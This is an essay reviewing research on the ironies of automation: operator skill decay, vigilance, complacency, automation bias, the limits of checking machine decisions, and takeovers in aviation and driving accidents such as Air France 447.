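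The experiment's main weakness is that participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether people would close it by using the library again. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has other reservations in *How does AI impact skill formation?* He notes that the assistant used GPT-4o, which was already an old model, and that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping its code by hand. Excluding those people, he says, the AI users were 25 per cent faster. He also argues that developers who learn less from each task may make up for it by doing more tasks. Someone who learned 75 per cent as much per task, for instance, would need to do a third more of them. Doing more tasks might also give a developer broader knowledge of the code, but Goedecke suspects that nothing really replaces working through it by hand.

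Whether skills fade at work also depends on what developers stop practising. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers to rate their work with and without AI. They reported that when they used AI, they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems by themselves, about as often with AI as without it. If these reports are accurate, developers who use AI still practise some of their skills, though not always by the same methods. Self-reports can't show whether they remained as good at these tasks.

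### Safer systems with less practised operators

Strauch's review found that Bainbridge's ironies were still unresolved in 2017. He identified them in many accidents, including some where the crew took over from the automation and made things worse. He also wrote that automation can hide a lack of skill, a problem Bainbridge had not described.

His example is a turboprop airliner that crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had failed his flight examinations as both first officer and captain before passing each on the second attempt. Such failures are rare, and at another airline only about 2 per cent of pilots failed. On instrument approaches he usually let the autopilot control the flight path, which it did well, but on this aircraft the pilot still had to control the speed. For at least 90 days before the accident he had flown in good visibility. That night he had to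 rely on his instruments in snow, and he let the speed fall too low for the aircraft to stay in the air. The autopilot had given his colleagues fewer chances to see that he lacked this skill, rather than taking away a skill he once had.

Strauch also blames training. Designers keep adding functions that operators must understand, while companies regard training as a cost and rarely provide more than regulators require. The US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that pilots often learn to use their automation on the job, without supervision. Asiana, whose flight 214 crashed at San Francisco that year, told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

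Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, came to a similar view from published case studies in three fields. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained, and they concluded that greater dependence on technology requires more skilled and practised people. How widespread the problems are can't be determined from these cases.

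Accident reports are generally a poor guide to this question, because nobody writes one when automation prevents a crash. Strauch himself points out that accidents in air transport, refineries and nuclear power stations had become rarer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote in 2017, the most recent fatal commercial jet accident there was Asiana's, four years earlier. He attributes the improvement to factors including more reliable equipment and better procedures and training.

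Operators' skill can decline while safety improves. Suppose a machine fails once a month and practised operators mishandle one failure in 100, which causes an accident about every eight years. A better machine fails once in ten years, but its operators are so out of practice that they mishandle half of the failures, fifty times the earlier rate. The plant still has an accident only once every twenty years. The owners could therefore be right to automate even if Bainbridge is entirely right about the operators. Training could make accidents rarer still.

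### Is human variability a defect?

Bainbridge worked in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker (2024) argue that the whole field has treated people as unreliable machine parts since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what humans and machines do best. On this view, variation in how people work is a fault to be removed through training, procedures, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker object that systems work largely because people vary what they do.

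They base this on the difference between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. In one study they cite, hospital staff had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, the staff had to connect and label cables, reset sensors and rearrange the screen to show rapid changes in blood pressure. The equipment would not have done its job without this extra work. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to create it every time.

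Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots who had flown those needed no further training. The pilots didn't know that the software existed, so when it pushed the nose down, they had little chance to work out how to respond.

This objection implies that automation leaves people more tasks than Bainbridge suggested. She described tasks that designers could not automate, most of which arise when something goes wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker add the small adjustments that people make every day, often unnoticed by others. An owner who removes the operators may find that an apparently automatic process depended on them even in normal conditions. Bainbridge would probably have agreed with part of this, since she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions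 and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

But not all variation is useful. Hollnagel and Dekker give examples of variation helping but don't measure how often it does, and they accept that it has to stay within limits. Ashby's law of requisite variety calls for varied responses, so an operator who responds differently to different faults may be doing what the plant requires. It doesn't help when an operator makes the temperature swing, because that varies the outcome.

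Everyday adjustments might also keep operators in practice, which would weaken Bainbridge's case, but Casner's results suggest that this has limits. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, yet almost all of them made mistakes when they had to navigate without the computer.

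## Watching a machine that rarely fails

An operator who has kept every skill can use those skills only after noticing that the machine has gone wrong. Noticing can be hard even though, on most shifts, the operator only has to look. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a patrol went on. They were well trained and had every reason to try, so the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

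### Mackworth's clock test

In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a blank white dial. A six-inch pointer moved round it one step per second, and the volunteers had to report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, there were 12 of these jumps in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred.

Volunteers began to miss more of the jumps after half an hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review concerned with tank crews, reports an initial loss of about 10 per cent, then a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break removed it completely. In another version, a telephone message urging volunteers to try harder sharply improved their performance.

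Bainbridge, relying on Mackworth, overstated the problem when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces three early curves from different laboratories. In one, detections fall from about 85 to 75 per cent, and in the other two from around 70 to just over 50 per cent, so people still noticed more than half the signals after the decline. In a plant where one missed fault could be disastrous, the 15 to 30 per cent of signals missed at the start may be more worrying than the decline.

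The size of the decline also depends on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies and found that the loss was small for stationary signals and essentially complete within about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals to tired eyes. He complained that none of the studies met his original standards, partly because most volunteers had little practice.

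### Less perceptive, more cautious or not looking

A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from other events, or may have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Researchers try to separate the two by counting false alarms as well as detections. If H is the share of signals that a watcher reports, and F is the share of other events that the watcher wrongly reports, the usual measures are

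sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

caution = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many studies the only change was that people became more cautious about reporting signals, perhaps because they learned during the session how rare the signals were. Sensitivity to signals seemed to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals or rapid events.

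A simpler possibility is that people stop looking. Suppose a watcher reports 90 per cent of signals and 3 per cent of other events, then starts to look away a third of the time. These rates fall to 60 and 2 per cent. Measured sensitivity drops from 3.2 to 2.3 and measured caution rises from 0.3 to 0.9, although neither has changed while the watcher is looking. *The vigilance decrement* treats this as a serious problem for earlier claims that sensitivity declines.

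*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that people stop noticing signals because keeping watch is demanding, whereas psychologists used to think the work was too dull to keep them alert. The evidence comes from studies of different tasks, brain activity, stress and people's ratings of their workload. Grier and colleagues (2003) similarly attributed these lapses to a shortage of the mental resources needed to process information, rather than to drowsiness. On this view, keeping watch uses up these resources faster than they recover.

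The evidence that keeping watch takes effort is better than the evidence that it drains a limited mental resource. Researchers often infer that the resource has run low from the same decline in performance that the shortage is supposed to explain, although some brain studies find that blood flow changes along with performance. Helton and Russell (2015), who favour the resource theory, describe a continuing dispute with researchers who blame boredom. Whichever side is right, an operator with nothing to do but watch can still have a high workload.

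### From the clock to the control room

Few operators today watch for one faint signal on an empty display, as subjects did in the laboratory experiments. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for a US nuclear weapons laboratory, acknowledges this criticism but says more realistic studies have not produced significantly different results.

The studies she describes are less conclusive than that. Researchers at the North American air defence command inserted simulated aircraft into operators' live picture and found no overall decline with time on watch, only a decline on the midnight shift. In another study, 42 camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23 per cent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. This is strong evidence that attention lapses, but not that it declines steadily. Thirty ships'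 officers in a realistic bridge simulator reacted more slowly after a four-hour watch than before it. But the researchers measured reaction time with a separate attention test, so the result doesn't show how many ships the officers would have missed.

Performance doesn't always decline in laboratory tasks with more to look at, either. In experiments by the psychologist Jack Adams and his colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* also found little change over time, although hundreds of earlier laboratory studies had found a decline. It is therefore risky to assume that a supervisor's attention will fail as quickly as Mackworth's results suggest. Missed signals seem to occur more widely than a decline over time.

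Automatic control adds a difficulty that Mackworth's clock did not have. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller can hide a fault by correcting for its effects. Suppose a plant draws 60 litres a minute from a tank, and the inlet valve can supply up to 100. The tank then springs a leak that grows by one litre a minute every hour. The controller keeps opening the valve further, so the level stays steady for 40 hours and then starts to fall. Someone working the valve by hand would probably have wondered why it needed to be so far open.

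### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people watch an automatic system less carefully once they are used to it. Their 40 participants flew a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

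For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Some of the constant routines were poor, so people may have looked less because the machine was consistent, as much as because it performed well.

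When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This is nearly the reverse of the clock test, where people had nothing else to do and still got worse. Parasuraman and colleagues seem to have found a problem of divided attention. People who have other work to do, as most supervisors do, spend less time on whichever part appears to be running well by itself.

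"Complacency" is a harsh word for this. It means checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants, so proving it requires knowing how often a sensible operator would have checked. Someone who is also steering and managing fuel has to neglect something. Still, the participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same three tasks and caught more of the failures, so the others could have done better.

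### Automation bias

Operators can also make mistakes by relying on a machine's advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. The students had to steer with a joystick, respond when gauges entered a red zone, and press a button at certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, whereas the gauges and map were always right.

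The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions at another six. Students made an error of omission when they missed an event because the aid was silent, and an error of commission when they followed a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Both are forms of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or its silence, when other available evidence contradicts it.

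Skitka's final report to NASA gives the average scores. The unaided group's score in the third row follows by subtraction from its total.

| Correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for those without it, and followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. The published summary says that people without the aid performed better, which is true of the events where the aid failed, but over the whole task the aided group got five more events right. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the aid would remain worthwhile until it failed at about one event in five. This estimate counts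 every error equally, though, and missing an engine fire does more harm than pressing a button late.

The students with the aid steered no better than those without it. The two groups found the task equally difficult and said they put in equal effort.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so excessive trust alone does not explain their errors. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they relied on it more than they said they trusted it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because these errors have several causes and training addresses only some of them.

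Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false alert of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine, though they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a follow-up with 144 students, those who worked in pairs made about as many errors as those who worked alone.

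### One error in ten thousand

It is sometimes reasonable not to check a machine's decisions. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 insurance claims and gets one wrong. A reviewer reads every decision, catches 70 per cent of errors, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct decisions. On average, the reviewer catches 0.7 errors and raises about 200 false alarms.

If p is the machine's error rate, h the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions wrongly flagged, then the proportion of flags that are right is

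ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to the same reviewer with machines of different quality.

| Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 180 | 80% |
| 100 | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 200 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 200 | 0.35% |

With the best machine, about 286 out of 287 flags are mistaken, even though the reviewer is no worse at the job. Colleagues who investigate the flags will soon stop taking them seriously. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, compared with only about 9,800 for one who reads carefully.

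A more cautious reviewer would raise fewer false alarms but miss many more errors. Suppose the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same and the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct decisions and one for errors. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer would have to be so cautious that they caught only about 2 per cent of errors. Mackworth's volunteers may have been moving in this direction when they became more reluctant to report a signal.

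Whether the owner should want the reviewer to continue depends on how much damage a missed error would do. If each decision takes a minute to read and each flag ten minutes to investigate, the work takes about 200 hours, or 286 hours for every error caught. That is absurd for a claim worth £100 but may be justified for a fault that could destroy an aircraft. The reviewer puts up with the tedium and the complaints about false alarms, while somebody else usually suffers the consequences of a missed error. It can therefore be sensible for the reviewer to stop looking, even when the owner would want the checks to continue.

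### Is monitoring an impossible task?

Bainbridge also argued that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task" even for an attentive operator. Engineers often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster, consider more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator then can't keep up well enough to confirm that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

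It is impossible only if checking an answer takes as much ability as producing one, and checking often takes much less. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting from 2, has to try 22 primes before reaching 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

Some answers can only be partly checked. If a computer plans a van's route through 20 towns, a dispatcher can easily confirm that it includes every town and comes to 300 kilometres. Confirming that no shorter route exists would mean solving the whole problem again. This doesn't matter if the firm will accept any route under 320 kilometres. A check that an answer is acceptable can be sound, provided someone has stated what counts as acceptable.

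Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the only immediate way to check a computer's judgement is to make the judgement again. A doctor checking a computer's reading of a scan, for example, may have to read the scan too. Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer's. She thought that if an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

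People who can't judge each decision in time may still be able to judge the machine's record once the results are known. If a machine gets one decision in 100 wrong, a random sample of 300 decisions has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. At one error in 10,000, the chance is 3 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal that a machine has become much worse, but it will rarely catch a single serious mistake.

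Operators may skip even an easy check. In the flying experiment, one glance at a gauge or the map could expose a wrong instruction. Catching an event that the aid had failed to announce was far more work, because students had to watch the gauges and map continuously. Yet they followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions and missed only 41 per cent of the unannounced events. Students without the aid handled nearly all of these events correctly, so the task was well within human ability. Bainbridge's argument accounts for operators who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, but not for these students, who didn't look at information that would have shown them the difference.

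## Taking over when the machine fails

To take over from a machine that has failed, an operator must notice the failure, work out what state the process is in, choose a response, carry it out by hand, and judge from the result whether it was right. The process keeps changing in the meantime, and an operator who was only watching it may have nothing to go on except a few hurried readings.

Bainbridge thought that if a plant can't shut itself down, the operator could do it by hand, as long as the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. An aircraft crew can't shut the plane down in flight, so they have to keep it flying while they find out what is wrong.

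### An autopilot that hid the strain

An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it, as the inlet valve did in the example of the leaking tank. The same thing happened on China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

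The outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, and a minute and a half later it lost power altogether. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could counter this only with the control surfaces on the wings, not with the rudder, so it gradually turned the control wheel to the left, to about 23 degrees. This kept the wings almost level, and the heading changed by only 4 degrees in about three minutes. The only signs that the situation was getting worse were the falling airspeed and the position of the wheel, which the captain wasn't holding and didn't regularly check.

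The captain was watching the airspeed. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds of deceleration, he disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster. The aircraft, already close to rolling out of control, rolled to the right and dived into cloud. The captain lost track of which way up he was, and the NTSB concluded that his actions had probably made things worse. He and the first officer thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the investigators found no evidence of this. The flight engineer thought the other three engines had failed too, but they were only idling. The captain recovered at about 9,500 feet, after he came out of the cloud and saw the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

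The NTSB found that the pilot knew about the engine problem all along, although *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the incident as an engine failure he didn't know about. He didn't notice how hard the autopilot was working to keep the aircraft straight, so another engine warning would not have helped him. The NTSB thought he would probably have noticed the growing forces if he had been flying by hand, as his training recommended. It named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

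### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing now and what it will do next. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting them into the future. An operator of the leaking tank might perceive that the valve is 90 per cent open, understand that water must be escaping, and project that the level will start to fall in ten hours. Someone who only reads the valve position would not know that the tank is leaking.

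Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested whether automation reduces this awareness. People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Their control ranged from making every decision themselves to leaving them all to the computer. The expert system then failed, and they had to carry on without it.

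People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Awareness suffered most under full automation, and keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the loss. Those who had relied on the computer could still report the basic facts, but understood less well what they meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had gone from working things out themselves to passively receiving the results. The experiment was much too short for anyone to lose a long-practised skill, so this problem can arise even among operators who have kept their skills.

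Kaber and Endsley looked for a better way to divide the work. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before they reached the centre, under ten arrangements from manual control to full automation. In some trials the automation cut out three times, and the students had to manage by hand for a minute. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked what was happening and what would happen next. These questions measured awareness separately from performance, so the experimenters did not have to infer a loss of awareness from poor results.

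The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which appears to report the same experiment, found poorer recovery from failures when the computer had been carrying out the task. An owner who chooses the arrangement that works best in normal running may therefore make takeovers harder.

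### Mode confusion

An attentive operator can still misread a machine by thinking it is in a different mode. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At an approach speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended.

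Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in simulators and through surveys in the 1990s, pointed out that automation had added a new form of this error. On a simple machine only the operator changes the mode, but cockpit automation can also change it by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having pressed anything, and to avoid the error must track the machine's actions as well as their own.

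Mode confusion can last much longer at sea. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, and the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna soon came loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, but the officers kept treating the positions as satellite fixes. More than a day later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. By the time anyone on the bridge had reason to take over, they had little time left to turn the ship. *On Your Watch*, an article on the accident, argues that automation can delay both the consequences of an error and the chances to detect it.

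### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

About ten minutes after the captain went to rest, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Two copilots were in the cockpit, and the less experienced one, in the right-hand seat, was flying.

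| Time | Since autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying took over and raised the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 seconds | The other copilot announced that they had lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display became correct again. The aircraft had climbed from 35,000 to about 37,000 feet. |
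| 2:10:51 | 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. |
| About 2:11:42 | 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ended. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the BEA found that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling.

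The two copilots were alert when the autopilot disconnected. They had discussed the turbulence ahead, warned the cabin crew and, about two minutes earlier, turned 12 degrees to avoid bad weather. The pilot flying readily noticed the disconnection and took the controls immediately, but the takeover went wrong in the steps that followed.

The weather and the probes started the emergency. Such storms were not exceptional for June, although several other flights had changed course to avoid them. Airlines, Airbus and regulators already knew that ice could block the probes, and Air France had begun replacing them with a different model two days before the crash.

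The automation made the failure harder to understand. Its computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the crew got no clear message about this, only a series of messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight control system had also switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling, and the pilot flying may not have fully grasped this. In this mode the aircraft could slow to a stall without the pilot pulling back on the stick, so he lacked a cue that older aircraft provide.

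The flight director probably misled him as well. Its steering bars disappeared when the speeds became unreliable and reappeared by themselves several times. Just before the continuous stall warning, they came back in a mode set to climb at 1,400 feet a minute, and neither pilot mentioned the change. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow them, perhaps believing they would hold the aircraft at its cruising level.

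The stall warning also became misleading. The designers had programmed the computers to reject readings of the wing's angle to the air whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. Late in the descent, when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if lowering the nose had caused the problem. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which was wrong but seemed to help because the warning stopped. The BEA thought it was probably too late by then to save the aircraft.

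Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Automation contributed indirectly to this gap, because pilots who cruise on autopilot get little practice flying by hand at that height unless their airline provides it in training.

The crew also coordinated badly. The captain had not formally named a deputy, and the copilots did not clearly tell each other what they were trying to do. The pilot not flying noticed the climb and asked his colleague to descend, but then went back to diagnosing the fault before the aircraft was stable. At one point he took control and the other pilot took it back almost immediately, and neither announced it. The Airbus sidesticks made this worse because neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his.

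The BEA did not assign each factor a share of the blame. An aircraft with less automation could also have lost its airspeed readings, but its pilots would already have been flying it. But in other cases the BEA examined, crews who lost their speed readings in cruise stayed close to their flight path, even though they did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre either and many doubted the stall warning. A sudden handover was therefore dangerous but did not have to be fatal. Even after the autopilot disconnected, the A330's controls would have kept it nearly level for a while without any nose-up or nose-down input. The pilot needed to know enough to hold back, a required skill that is easy to overlook.

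French courts have disagreed about who was to blame. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023 because it found carelessness but no certain causal link to the crash. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" because they could have dealt earlier with the known dangers of probe icing and inadequate training. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to France's highest court. The conviction concerns legal fault and does not contradict the BEA's finding that the crew's actions contributed to the accident.

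### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes reversed the usual order of a takeover, because software intervened while the pilots were flying by hand. A faulty sensor falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, so the software, called MCAS, began to push the nose down. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

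Hollnagel and Dekker's point that the pilots didn't know about the software holds only for the first crash. After it, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots how to cut off the electric motor it used. The Ethiopian crew cut off the motor, but then couldn't move the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Pilots need to be told about an automatic system, but that may not be enough if they have only seconds to respond and the only way to respond takes more strength than they have.

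### How long drivers need

Some partly automated cars require the driver to watch the road all the time. Others let the driver do something else, as long as they can take over on request. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the start of the hazard, until the driver first responds with the steering wheel or pedals.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to take over. A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels about 90 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or had been looking at something other than the road. They responded faster in urgent situations and if they had already been through another takeover in the same experiment. A slow response doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have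 acted sooner, because people with plenty of time may use it. But drivers who have just practised a takeover in an experiment may also be quicker than somebody whose car has worked perfectly for a year.

Recordings from ordinary roads suggest that drivers are often poorly prepared to take over. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly 300 occasions when drivers switched off Tesla's Autopilot on motorways. The drivers spent less time looking at the road just before they took over than they did afterwards. None of these takeovers was an emergency, so the drivers may have looked away because they judged it safe.

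Drivers can also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In a simulator experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably after the automation switched off. If both results apply on real roads, a ten-second warning would give most drivers time to take the wheel, but at 120 kilometres an hour they would then travel more than a kilometre before steering steadily.

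## When automation lowers the demand on people

Most of the evidence so far comes from cases where something went wrong. Most of the time, though, automatic systems do what their owners want, and the people who run them usually get better results, often with less effort. Many jobs have also become easier to learn, and a few have disappeared. All of this is in tension with Norbert Wiener's claim that an automated world demands more thought from people.

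### Easier work until the machine fails

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if it did more at the same stage of the work or took over a later stage, such as choosing the action as well as analysing the information. Because automation has no unit of measurement, they ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

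| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

With a higher degree of automation (DOA), people did better in normal running and worse after a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result for workload is less certain than the others. Automation reduced it in six of the 12 experiments, made no difference in four and increased it in two, so the average effect only bordered on statistical significance.

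The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments where the less automated system only helped to analyse the situation and the more automated one also helped to choose the action. The average tau in these experiments was +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 after a failure. An operator whose computer identifies the leaking tank still has to think about what to do, unless the computer also picks the valve. But the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing their other results, and they had only six experiments to go on.

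After the automation failed, these operators did the same manual task that others had been doing all along, and did it worse because they had been out of the control loop. Their poor performance doesn't mean that the work itself had become harder. The lumberjack effect therefore counts against automation only where the operator is expected to take over. Elsewhere, people get the better performance and perhaps a lighter workload.

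### Professionals in a simulated nuclear plant

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. A computerised procedure system guided eight crews through tests of pressure-relief equipment. The crews used a manual version of the system and three increasingly automated ones. In some scenarios a valve failed to close.

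Crews with more automation handled the stuck valve no worse than crews with less, and scored higher on a test of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex technology differs in kind from simple technology, so nobody should expect experiments on simpler tasks to predict how people will perform in a control room.

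Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The valve had failed but the procedure system had kept working, and a working aid should help people deal with a broken valve. They also criticised the awareness test, in which operators had to identify the important readings rather than report their current values. A good operator could answer much of the test from general knowledge. The crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured performance in normal running, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference after the fault. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies in complex workplaces.

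The point about the valve is a good defence of the lumberjack effect, but it doesn't support Norbert Wiener's argument much. Something went wrong in the simulated plant, and the crews with more automation seem to have been at least as able to handle it as the crews with less. If valves and pumps break more often than the software that guides the response, more automation may help operators even in emergencies.

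### Help at the wrong time

Average workload can also make automation look more helpful than it is. Earl Wiener, the aviation researcher whom Bainbridge cited, described "clumsy" automation, which reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is high. For example, a flight computer can follow a programmed route for hours while the crew has little else to do. But if a controller assigns a different runway as the plane nears the airport, the crew has to enter and check a new route while slowing down, descending and talking on the radio. Dawes (2013) quotes Earl Wiener's complaint that this creates bottlenecks "where pilots are least able to deal with them".

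Suppose a two-hour flight uses 30 per cent of a pilot's mental capacity for the first 110 minutes and 80 per cent for the last ten. A new computer cuts the first figure to 10 per cent but raises the second to 95. Average workload falls by half, from 34 to 17 per cent, but the pilot's spare capacity on the approach drops from 20 per cent to 5.

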